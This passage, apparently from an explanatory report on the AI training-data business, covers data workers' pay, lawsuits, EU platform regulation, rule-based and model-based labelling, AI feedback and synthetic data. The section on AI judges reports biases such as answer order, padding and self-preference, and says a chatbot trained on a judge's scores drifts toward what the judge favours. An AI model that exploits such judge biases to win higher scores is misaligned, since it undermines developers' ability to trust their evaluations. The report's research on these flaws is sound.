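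Work for ordinary companies may also require fewer outside specialists than the current business does. Foody writes that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge, how a task is done in general and how a particular company does it. Mercor can hire a former banker to explain how to assess a business loan. But if Citi wants a model to follow its own lending rules and handle exceptions the way its credit officers do, the people who know how already work there. Mercor could charge for the tests, software and training, while Citi's own employees supplied most of the human judgment.

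## What do data workers earn, and will they keep coming?

Vendors can only sell work that people are willing to do at the price on offer. Some do it for little more than a dollar an hour, while others can ask for hundreds:

| Data workers | When | Pay per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 2014–17 | $1.77 median | Logged earnings, including time on unfinished tasks |
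| Kenyans labelling text for OpenAI | 2021–22 | $1.32–2 | Take-home pay |
| Egyptians on various platforms | 2025 | $1.22 average | Survey answers |
| American data workers | 2025 | $15 median | Survey answers, paid hours only |
| Video reviewers at Mercor | November 2025 | $21, then $16 | Rate offered |
| Software engineers | October 2026 | Up to $120 | Advertised rate |
| Physicists | October 2026 | Up to $170 | Advertised rate |
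| Civil rights lawyers | October 2026 | Up to $400 | Advertised rate |

### From an hourly rate to a year's income

The Mechanical Turk figure is the best measured. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used data from a browser extension that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. The extension logged when they accepted and submitted 3.8 million tasks. Only 4% of the workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

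Workers lose far more unpaid time to unfinished tasks than to searching for new ones, though they often complain about the searching. They spent almost a third of the logged time, 45,778 hours, on tasks they gave up and returned without pay. Gaps between tasks added only 4,603 hours, but Hara and colleagues counted only gaps of up to a minute, so they missed longer searches. The typical returned task took 28 seconds while the average took over six minutes, so a few long tasks account for most of the lost hours. Some of those workers may have walked away from their computers. Leaving out all the time spent on returned tasks would raise average hourly pay by about half, but most workers would still earn far less than the minimum wage.

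The main recent evidence on American data workers is the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 people by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which the union converts to $22,620 a year by assuming 52 weeks of work. The hourly rate leaves out unpaid waiting. 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers with no tasks available, and only 30% were paid for such time. Counting eight unpaid hours a week on top of the 29 paid ones lowers the rate to $11.76. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The union campaigns for these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so hardship could be less common than the survey suggests.

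Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed roughly 700 people for *Data Work in Egypt* and found average pay of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than their figure of $1.01 for Egyptian workers in general. But the average monthly income from platforms was $59, less than half the minimum wage, and almost half of those who reported their earnings had made under $30 in the previous month. People spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms, partly because nearly half had another job and partly because tasks arrived unpredictably.

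PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, takes its rates for specialists from recruiters' adverts. At $400 an hour, a lawyer would earn the American survey's $22,620 in 57 hours, but $400 is the top rate and the adverts don't guarantee that many hours. Mercor pays an average of about $130 a day per contractor, equivalent to less than an hour and a half of work at its advertised average rate of about $95 an hour. If the same contractors earned that every day for a year, they would each make a little under $50,000 and would have to buy their own health insurance.

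### Why pay differs so much

The pay a vendor has to offer depends mostly on what else the worker could do with the time. The median American lawyer earned about $151,000 in 2024, or $73 an hour over a full-time year, so an offer of $15 an hour would attract almost no lawyers. Rates go higher when a job needs an unusual combination of skills. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) lists Mercor adverts for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a doctor with experience of primary care in Rwanda. Rwanda doesn't have many doctors, and few of them will have time to spare.

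A formal qualification raises pay only if few people have it. On Mechanical Turk, tasks with an entry requirement paid a median of $2.63 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks open to anyone. The most common requirement was a good approval rate, which a large number of workers had.

Pay also depends on where the worker lives. One Egyptian told Raymond and her colleagues that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. That may be an extreme case or an exaggeration, but workers elsewhere behave as if the gap is large. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 platform workers in Bangladesh, 15 of whom labelled data. Some posed as Americans, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location. They would have had little reason to do this if customers paid only for the quality of the work.

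Workers with few alternatives also keep less of what the customer pays. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyans to label violent and sexual text. The workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, at most 16% of what OpenAI paid. Mercor's contractors get about two-thirds of what its customers pay. Some of the difference paid for Sama's offices, managers and staff benefits, which Mercor doesn't have to provide for people working at home. But a labeller in Nairobi also has fewer alternatives than a lawyer who dislikes Mercor's offer and can go to Handshake or back to her clients.

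### Stopping a project overnight

High pay doesn't make the work secure. Katya took a job through Mercor training a chatbot for a client that managers wouldn't name. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid very well, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment.

The same thing happens to thousands of people at once. On 11 November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project on which contractors reviewed videos for Meta. They had expected it to last until December. Ngo (2025) reports in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Mercor then offered them places on a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who accepted said the tasks were almost the same. Mercor said the new project would give people steadier work, and Foody said the company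 had always described Musen as temporary. Both statements may be true, but Mercor would hardly have cut pay by 24% if it had expected trouble filling the places.

Vendors can do this because they have many more screened applicants than work, so they can recruit again within days when the next order arrives. They would be much more careful with people they couldn't replace. The Rwandan doctor could probably negotiate a higher rate, and perhaps a minimum number of hours, but most specialists are easier to find.

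A regular job gives limited protection if the employer depends on one customer. On 16 April 2026, after losing a contract with Meta, Sama gave 1,108 employees in Nairobi six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Workers there had been labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, and in February some of them had told Swedish newspapers that they saw wearers having sex and using the toilet. The timing suggests that the workers lost their jobs because some of them spoke out. Sama said only that Meta had ended the contract and that it couldn't secure an extension, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*.

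### Who takes specialist work, and why?

Some specialists take this work because their own occupations have become less secure. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, has been working for Mercor, criticising news articles written by AI. He reasons that AI would advance without him: "If I were to stop doing this, would that stop it?" Katie Williams, a video editor, captions and rates video clips, and jokes to friends that she is training AI to take her job. Both spoke to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism. In the union's survey, 36% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed this about other people's jobs.

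Others keep their profession and do data work for extra money. Amanda Brown, who teaches biology at a Texas university, took jobs through Mercor and Handshake because the pay looked good. She found that the hours grew, the deadlines tightened and the feedback was demoralising. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing. Within about a week, she said, the model no longer needed her corrections. She came to feel she was making AI "more of a monster" and left for a job in sales.

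Workers also describe things they like. Katya had fun with the models and said it felt like a real job. People in the American survey valued flexible hours and work that was accessible to them. In Egypt, 83% gave financial need as their main reason, but many also liked working from home. Rahman and Sultana found that poorer communities in Bangladesh regard platform work as a prestigious technology job. People who couldn't afford a computer rented one at a cyber café and learned from online videos in languages they barely understood.

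So far the complaints haven't produced a shortage of workers. Data annotator was fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States in 2026, and specialists now make up 30% of the people on Prolific. AI may even increase the supply. If it reduces the demand for journalists or video editors, more of them will look for other work and accept lower rates because their alternatives have got worse. A developer that automates part of a profession could then find it easier to hire people from that profession, at least for a few years.

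### Can people who stop practising stay expert?

That extra supply may be useful for only a few years. Suppose the housing lawyer who writes tasks about tenants' deposits gave up her practice in 2023. Since July 2024, most landlords in California have been barred from asking for a deposit of more than one month's rent, and since April 2025 they have had to photograph a home after the tenant leaves. She can look up both rules in minutes. But it's much harder to look up how small claims judges treat a blurred photograph, or what landlords have started to argue now that they need pictures, which she would have learned from her own cases if she were still practicing.

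Experts who leave their profession fall out of date faster in some subjects than in others. A mathematician who left university five years ago can still check most proofs, but a cancer specialist who left a hospital then may not know the current standard treatment for some tumours. People who leave also lose the ability to invent realistic tasks, because they no longer see which problems clients bring. A vendor's screening interview may not detect these gaps, since a retired doctor can still talk fluently about medicine as it was when she stopped practising.

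But specialists can usually do data work without leaving their profession. The average Mercor contractor seems to do an hour or two a day, which a practising lawyer can fit into the evening. Developers also need few people compared with the size of the professions. By Foody's figures, Mercor's experts across all fields do the work of about 4,800 full-time people, while the United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers. A vendor worried about stale knowledge could hire only people who still practise and pay them a little more.

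A real shortage is more likely to develop slowly. If law firms use AI for the work that junior lawyers used to learn from, fewer lawyers will have ten years' experience a decade from now. Developers could still find plenty of people with law degrees, but people who can recognise a bad argument that sounds good would be scarcer and more expensive. Narrow specialities would probably run short first because they already have few experts.

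### Employees or contractors?

Most lawsuits against data vendors are about whether their workers are really independent contractors. Under its ABC test, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business or trade that does the same kind of work. Employees are entitled to minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of expenses.

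Steve McKinney sued Scale AI under this law in December 2024. He alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused their pay when a task ran over its time limit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). His complaint also described software that took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026 (King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*). King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, takes it as a sign that vendors would struggle to pass the ABC test at trial. That seems right, because labelling data is a data-labelling company's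 usual business. But the settlement doesn't decide the question, and $12.5 million is only about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

Similar cases are at earlier stages. The firm behind a suit against Scale also sued Surge in California. The complaint seeks unpaid wages and alleges that Surge makes contractors do a great deal of training and testing without pay before they can start a project (Dzieza, *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*). In Texas, a suit filed on 8 May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The US Department of Labor opened an inquiry into Scale but dropped it in 2025, so workers are relying mainly on private lawsuits.

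Vendors use monitoring software to check that people paid by the hour are working and to stop contractors from passing off a chatbot's answers as their own. But the software also makes contractors look more like employees, which gets vendors into trouble, and it collects sensitive information. By late April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions over its data breach, some with claims that went well beyond the breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* lists allegations that Mercor shared data from contractors' computers with clients and used their recorded interviews to train AI. Mercor disputes the claims, according to The Jerusalem Post.

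Lawyers and doctors may have a weaker claim to employee status than people who label pictures. California exempts some licensed professionals from the ABC test while they practise their profession, and courts would have to decide whether writing a rubric about deposits counts as practising law.

Other disputes concern psychological harm. A separate group of Scale's contractors say they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate support. Rachael Sawyer, who rates Google's AI products, said her job came to include flagging violent and sexual material, which nobody had mentioned when she started. In Kenya, Daniel Motaung is suing Meta over exploitation and harm to his mental health as a content moderator at Sama's Nairobi office. His case and a related one are now cleared for trial, according to Serrari Group. Content moderators remove material from social networks and don't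 necessarily produce training data, but they see much the same images. A ruling against Meta could also make other technology companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers.

Data workers struggle to organise because they rarely meet and often sign agreements not to discuss their work. Egyptian workers have built groups on Facebook and WhatsApp, and one worker runs about 20 of them. When some workers complained together about a pay cut, the platform they worked on banned them. In 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated or labelled material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Turkopticon and the Alphabet Workers Union publicise bad conditions and press companies to improve them, but they don't bargain for most data workers.

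### Would regulation speed up automation or make the work steadier?

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers platforms that organise paid work using automated monitoring or decision-making, including work done entirely online. It would therefore probably apply to vendors such as Mercor and Toloka when their workers are in the EU, wherever the company is based.

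National law must now presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Genuinely self-employed people also get some protection. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other.

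Sacra's *Surge AI labor misclassification risk* sets out the case that rules like these would damage the vendors. If Surge had to pay for overtime, breaks and training, every project would cost more and large teams would be harder to assemble quickly. Developers would then have more reason to give the work to models.

The size of this effect depends on the worker. Suppose an American contractor earns $15 an hour for 29 hours a week and waits another eight hours unpaid. Paying her for the waiting would raise her weekly wage from $435 to $555, and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes would bring the total to $597, or 37% more than before. For a lawyer who earns $150 for every hour she works and has no unpaid waiting, those taxes would add at most 7.65%. Developers already spend far more on computing than on specialists, so they would barely notice the second increase.

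The first increase is large, but it wouldn't necessarily eliminate many jobs. If a model can do a task well for a few cents, the developer already has good reason to replace a worker who costs $15 an hour. The law threatens a job only if the work is worth more than $15 an hour to the developer but less than about $20.60, the new cost of each productive hour. A good deal of general crowd work may fall in that range, but very little specialist work does.

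Unions argue that better conditions would also produce better data, and the survey offers some support for this. 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks they hadn't been properly trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One of Google's raters had her time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words cut from 30 minutes to 15. A company that had to pay for idle time would try to schedule work more evenly, and one that expected to keep people for a year would have more reason to train them. Car companies accepted higher costs to get better data when they moved labelling from open platforms to managed teams.

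Employment law can require a company to pay for waiting time, but Sama's employees found that it doesn't oblige developers to keep ordering work. It also doesn't apply everywhere, so a vendor that finds French labellers too expensive can send simple tasks, such as labelling pictures of cats, to Egypt, which the directive doesn't cover. The vendor can't do this with a task that needs someone who has recently argued a case in a French court.

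## Can AI models do the labelling and judging themselves?

A developer saves more by automating a simple task than by moving it to a cheaper country. Researchers were trying to avoid hand labelling well before chatbots existed. In one of the most successful early methods, experts wrote rules instead of labels.

### Labelling with rules

As a doctoral student at Stanford, Alex Ratner kept offering new algorithms to his lab's medical collaborators. They told him they didn't much care about the algorithms but would like help labelling their data, he recalled on the podcast Chain of Thought in April 2026. His group developed a form of weak supervision, in which experts write rough rules that label data in bulk and software estimates how much to trust each rule.

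Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, use the example of finding sentences in medical papers that report a chemical causing a disease. Each rule is a few lines of code that answers yes, no or nothing at all. Here are two of them in plain English:

1. If the word "causes" stands between the chemical and the disease, with the chemical first, answer yes.
2. If a medical database lists the chemical as a treatment for the disease, answer no.

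These rules conflict on a sentence like "We found no evidence that magnesium causes pre-eclampsia." Doctors give magnesium to women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, so the first rule gives yes and the second gives no. The software weighs the rules much as the Dawid–Skene method weighs crowd workers. Suppose it has estimated that the first rule is right 70% of the time and the second 90%, and that yes and no are equally common. The chance of these two results is 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9) if the truth is no and 0.07 (0.7 × 0.1) if it is yes. The software therefore labels the sentence "no" with 79% confidence (0.27 ÷ 0.34), and the label counts for less in training than a certain one would.

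As with crowd workers, the software can estimate those accuracies from how often the rules agree. If two rules are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and err independently, the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). If there are three rules, and rules 1 and 2 agree on 66% of sentences, rules 1 and 3 on 62%, and rules 2 and 3 on 74%, the differences are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.48. For rule 2, multiplying 0.32 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.24 gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so its accuracy *a* is 90%. The same steps give 70% for rule 1 and 80% for rule 3. Snorkel uses a more general method that handles many rules at once, but it also relies on how often the rules agree.

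Shared mistakes are a danger here too. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which five rules are near-perfect and independent, while five others are copies of one rule that is right only half the time. Because the copies always agree, software that assumes all the rules are independent rates the copies as 100% accurate and the good rules as no better than guessing. Snorkel therefore also checks for rules that agree more often than independent rules would, and avoids counting them as separate evidence.

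The last step is to train a neural network on the labels. The network can learn patterns that none of the rules cover. One sentence in the medical papers described a muscle disease "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". None of the group's 33 rules applied to it, but the network classified it correctly.

Snorkel labels data using rules that experts write. In a test, specialists using it built models 2.8 times faster than by labelling by hand, and the models scored 45.5% higher on average than ones trained on seven hours of hand labels. Across several medical and other datasets, models trained with Snorkel scored within 3.6% of those trained on large hand-labelled collections. But experts still had to write the rules and label a small set of examples for testing. The method also works only for judgments that someone can put into code. A rule can look for the word "causes",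 but it would be very hard to write one that recognises sarcasm.

### How Snorkel AI came to hire experts

Ratner and his colleagues founded Snorkel AI in 2019 to sell labelling software based on this research, and investors valued it at $1 billion two years later, according to Fortune (2021). In a May 2025 press release on Business Wire, the company promoted a new product called Expert Data-as-a-Service. It had started selling finished datasets, rubrics and training environments, and it now relies on tens of thousands of human experts to make them, Deutscher reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026).

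Snorkel's revenue run rate rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to a Reuters interview relayed in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* ("AI gold rush! Demand for training data explodes and Snorkel AI's valuation soars to $3.5 billion") (張, 2026). Ratner put it at $375 million in September 2026. The company charges per data product instead of for its experts' hours, and it hasn't published what share of its revenue goes to those experts. A dollar of its revenue may therefore pay for more software and less human work than a dollar of Mercor's.

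Snorkel set out to reduce hand labelling but ended up recruiting many people. This is probably partly because language models can now follow written labelling instructions, so customers have less need for software that turns rules into labels. Customers still need examples of what their models get wrong, and a model is a poor source of examples that it can't yet handle itself. Ratner told Chain of Thought that such examples are sometimes the only thing Snorkel gets paid for.

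Snorkel's experts design the scenarios and scoring criteria, while AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026) ("Demand for AI training data surges and Snorkel AI's valuation triples to $3.5 billion"). Ratner says that 40% to 50% of the time spent on each piece of data still goes into review, which he calls "basically labeling". He also told Reuters that people will be involved in all of the data that AI labs use for the foreseeable future. He has a product to sell, and his prediction is weaker than it sounds because it would be true even if one expert spent only an hour on a million examples.

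### Where language models match people

A language model can label text by following the same instructions a person would get, called a codebook, without code or training examples. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tested this on 6,183 tweets and news articles, with tasks such as judging whether a text was relevant to a subject and what position it took. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

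"Accuracy" here means agreement with research assistants whom the researchers had trained. The study therefore showed that ChatGPT was a better substitute for the assistants than the crowd, but it could not show that ChatGPT was better than the assistants. ChatGPT was also more consistent than either group, but this is less impressive because a model can make the same mistake every time.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares labellers with one another instead of treating any one person's labels as the truth. It uses yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled every text without discussing it. Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers labelled the same texts. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the students about as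 often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often.

The models also tended to disagree about the texts that divided the students, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement improved both among people and between people and models. A language model had helped to write the codebooks, which might have made them unusually easy for models to follow, but the main findings held when the researchers repeated the exercise with the original, more detailed codebooks from three published studies.

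So for this kind of task, there is no longer a good reason to pay a general crowd to label data in bulk, and there is little reason to pay graduate students except to write the codebook, settle unclear cases and check a sample.

Finer distinctions are harder for models to label. For *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts met weekly for six months to label tutoring transcripts and refine a codebook. Models using the codebook then labelled what tutors were doing at each point in a lesson, and matched the experts' agreed labels only 57.8% of the time. The experts evidently knew things about tutoring that they hadn't managed to write down.

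The researchers then had six models apply the experts' first draft of the codebook to 6,595 remarks. Experts labelled the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their labels, and a model used the explanations to revise the draft. Accuracy rose to 64.9% with only a few more hours of experts' time. Two automatic methods of improving the instructions, which had no correct labels to learn from, did worse than the unrevised draft. The revision method therefore cut six months of expert work to days, but the work that remained was very important, and the models were still wrong about a third of the time by the experts' standard.

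These comparisons depend heavily on which people the models are measured against. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Locally recruited students were right 80.8% of the time, and workers from Prolific 69%. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English did no better than the rest. A model that scored 75% would be more accurate than the Prolific workers but less accurate than the students.

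Some labels also have no single correct answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites evidence that people are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own race. A model can predict the most common answer, and perhaps how a particular group would respond. But a developer who wants to know whether Bangladeshi women find a street safe has to ask some of them, if only to check the model's prediction.

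### What a mixed system costs

Many labelling projects now combine a model with people. Suppose a company has 100,000 messages to label. People charge $0.50 per message, so labelling them all by hand costs $50,000. A model costs $0.002 per message, or $200 in total. If the company then pays people to check the 10% of messages whose model labels it trusts least, that adds $5,000, for a total of $5,200.

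That is a saving of almost 90%, but 96% of what remains still goes on human work. A cheaper model would hardly reduce the bill further. It depends mainly on how many messages people see and what they charge, and the difficult ones may need more expensive people:

| Who labels the messages | Total cost |
|---|---|
| People label all 100,000 at $0.50 | $50,000 |
| Model labels all, people redo 10,000 at $0.50 | $5,200 |
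| Model labels all, better-qualified people redo 10,000 at $2 | $20,200 |
| Model labels all, specialists redo 10,000 at $5 | $50,200 |

In the last row, the model now produces nine-tenths of the labels, but the company spends no less on people. The paid work now goes to a few specialists instead of the general crowd.

The company also has to send people the messages that the model is most likely to have mislabelled. If the model labels 100,000 messages with 90% accuracy, it makes 10,000 mistakes. Suppose people redo 10,000 messages, including half of those the model got wrong, and label 90% of them correctly. That leaves 5,000 errors in the messages nobody checked and 1,000 in those people redid, so 94% of the labels are correct. If the company had picked the 10,000 messages at random, they would have included only 1,000 of the model's mistakes. People would have added 1,000 of their own,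 so the $5,000 would have bought no improvement.

The tutoring study found that disagreement among several models is a good way to choose which items to give to people. A score used by He and colleagues measures this disagreement from 0, when all the models give the same label, to 1, when each gives a different one. Six models that split three against three score 0.39. But the score can't reveal a mistake that all six make. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors, like crowd workers who click on a piano when asked for a keyboard.

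The only sure way to find errors the models share is for people to check some of the messages on which the models agree. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would cost $500 at the crowd's rate and measure a 6% error rate to within about 1.5 points. The margin hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so the same $500 would be enough for 100 million messages. This paid checking is likely to last, but it doesn't need to grow as companies label more data.

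How people check a model's labels also matters. Munir and colleagues found that workers who see a plausible label from a model are much more likely to confirm it than to make the effort to disagree. Correcting a program's tags worked well for the Penn Treebank, but its annotators had graduate training in linguistics. For a reliable measure of accuracy, the checkers should label the sample without seeing the model's answers.

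### Replacing people's comparisons

Anthropic made the best-known early attempt to replace the human comparisons used in RLHF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without paying people to read large numbers of harmful answers. For *Constitutional AI*, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

Suppose a landlord asks how to lock a tenant out, and the chatbot explains how to change the locks. In the first stage, the chatbot uses one of the principles to criticise its answer, then writes a better one, perhaps explaining that landlords need a court order. Training teaches the chatbot to imitate the revised answers. In the second stage, the chatbot writes two answers and a model chooses the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, and the rest works as in ordinary RLHF.

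AI feedback replaced one large task, but people still did several others. The model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but the reward model trained on them also learned from 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and crowd workers judged whether the method had worked.

In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one model to summarise Reddit posts using people's comparisons of summaries, and another using a language model's comparisons. Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's 71% of the time, and those from the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When the judges compared the two trained models directly, they had no preference. Summaries are easy to judge, so we can't infer much from this result about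 work that is harder to judge, such as merger memos.

AI feedback has since become routine. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that models generated over 98% of the data used in post-training, and that the company needed only about 20,000 examples from people. Those figures understate the human contribution, because Nvidia began by generating data with a chatbot that the French company Mistral had already post-trained. Moonshot AI's report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes the model scoring its own open-ended answers against rubrics, some written by the company's data team. In January 2026 Anthropic published a far longer constitution for its model Claude and said that Claude uses it to generate training conversations and rank possible answers.

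People still decide what these models should aim for, and they write the principles, the tests and some of the rubrics. This work has a large effect on the final model but employs very few people. The developer's own staff do much of it, so it doesn't bring vendors much business.

### What AI judges get wrong

An AI judge can agree with people very often and still have biases that a model trained on its verdicts will exploit. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the human judges agreed with each other on 81%. But when the researchers showed GPT-4 the same two answers in the opposite order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

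The researchers also tested whether padding would fool AI judges. They took answers that contained a list, had a model reword the list, and added the new version to the original, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 was still easily swayed by longer answers that weren't just repetition. AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots, had a version of GPT-4 compare each chatbot's answers with a fixed set. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the model that had written the fixed set to be brief or to go into detail. It won 22.9% of comparisons when brief and 64.3% when detailed. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. To confirm that the correction had improved the test, the researchers compared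 its rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

Judges may also favour their own style. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, though the researchers thought the evidence too limited to be sure. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Among models trained to recognise their own summaries, the ones that became better at it also favoured their own summaries more.

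The AI judges in these experiments are now very old, and newer ones are probably harder to fool with padding. People have similar weaknesses. The attorneys, for example, tended to prefer longer legal answers. But when a developer hires many raters, their different biases partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge applies the same bias to every answer. Training a chatbot on millions of that judge's scores steadily pushes the chatbot towards whatever the judge favours.

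Developers can show an AI judge each pair of answers in both orders, correct for answer length, or use a judge from another company. As with rubrics, these fixes deal only with faults that somebody has already noticed, and a person is usually needed to find new ones. This takes far fewer hours than comparing every pair of answers, but it is hard to automate because another model may have the same bias.

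### Training on data that models write

A model can write the questions and answers as well as judge them. Ratner, who has worked on synthetic data for almost 15 years, compares the idea of a model teaching itself this way to a snake eating its own tail. He argues that a student who knows nothing about ancient Sumerian theology can't write a good course on it. He accepts that synthetic data works for distillation, in which a large model writes examples to train a smaller one.

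*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training models on AI-generated text can be dangerous. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, a decline they called model collapse. Given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

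Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose 1% of tenants' questions are about mobile homes, and a model generates 100 new questions in which each subject is as likely to come up as in the real data. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none is about mobile homes. In that case, a model that learned only from those questions could never bring the subject back. If each new model learned only from the last one's questions, there would be a 99% chance that mobile homes eventually disappeared and a 1% chance that they became the only subject. Generating more questions each time slows this process but doesn't stop it.

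Developers can keep the real data, however. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when every generation learns from all the earlier data, real and synthetic. In a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first.

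This is because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The second batch is half of the data, the third is a third, and so on. The third batch therefore shifts the result by only a third as much as it would alone, and adds only a ninth as much squared error. The total squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. Similarly, small language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic stories replaced the real ones, but not when the stories accumulated.

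Model collapse is therefore a weak argument for paying people to produce new data. Developers can avoid it by continuing to train on the human text they already have. They also filter what their models write, and neither experiment included careful filtering.

Synthetic data has worked at a large scale for years. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose pretraining text was 40% synthetic, much of it written by GPT-4o. The model outscored GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions, so Ratner's comparison with an ignorant student is too pessimistic, at least for subjects where software can check the answers. But Microsoft started from passages of web pages, books and code that its researchers had selected for quality, so much of the knowledge came from people whom Microsoft hadn't paid to write training data.

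Paid experts can play a similar role by writing a few examples for a model to vary. A housing lawyer might write 20 deposit disputes, and a model could turn them into 20,000 by changing the dates, the damage and the landlord's excuses. She can't read all 20,000, and Munir and colleagues note that once synthetic datasets reach millions of examples, people can only spot-check them. Spot checks measure common errors well but are likely to miss rare ones. If one example in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one, while a dataset of 10 million would contain about 1,000 such mistakes.

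## Can AI learn from automatic checks and ordinary use instead?

People can read only a few of the examples a model writes, but for some tasks software can check every one. A developer can then train the model on the results of those checks, called verifiable rewards, with no human or AI judge. Training on an automatic score is older than chatbots. SemiAnalysis points out that reinforcement learning also produced the programs that mastered chess and Go, where the rules determine the winner.

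### Sixteen attempts at one program

Suppose the task is to write a program that takes the date a tenant in California moved out and gives the last day for returning the deposit, 21 days later. Someone has written a few tests. A move-out date of 3 March should give 24 March, and 20 December should give 10 January. A date of 15 February should give 8 March, or 7 March in a leap year.

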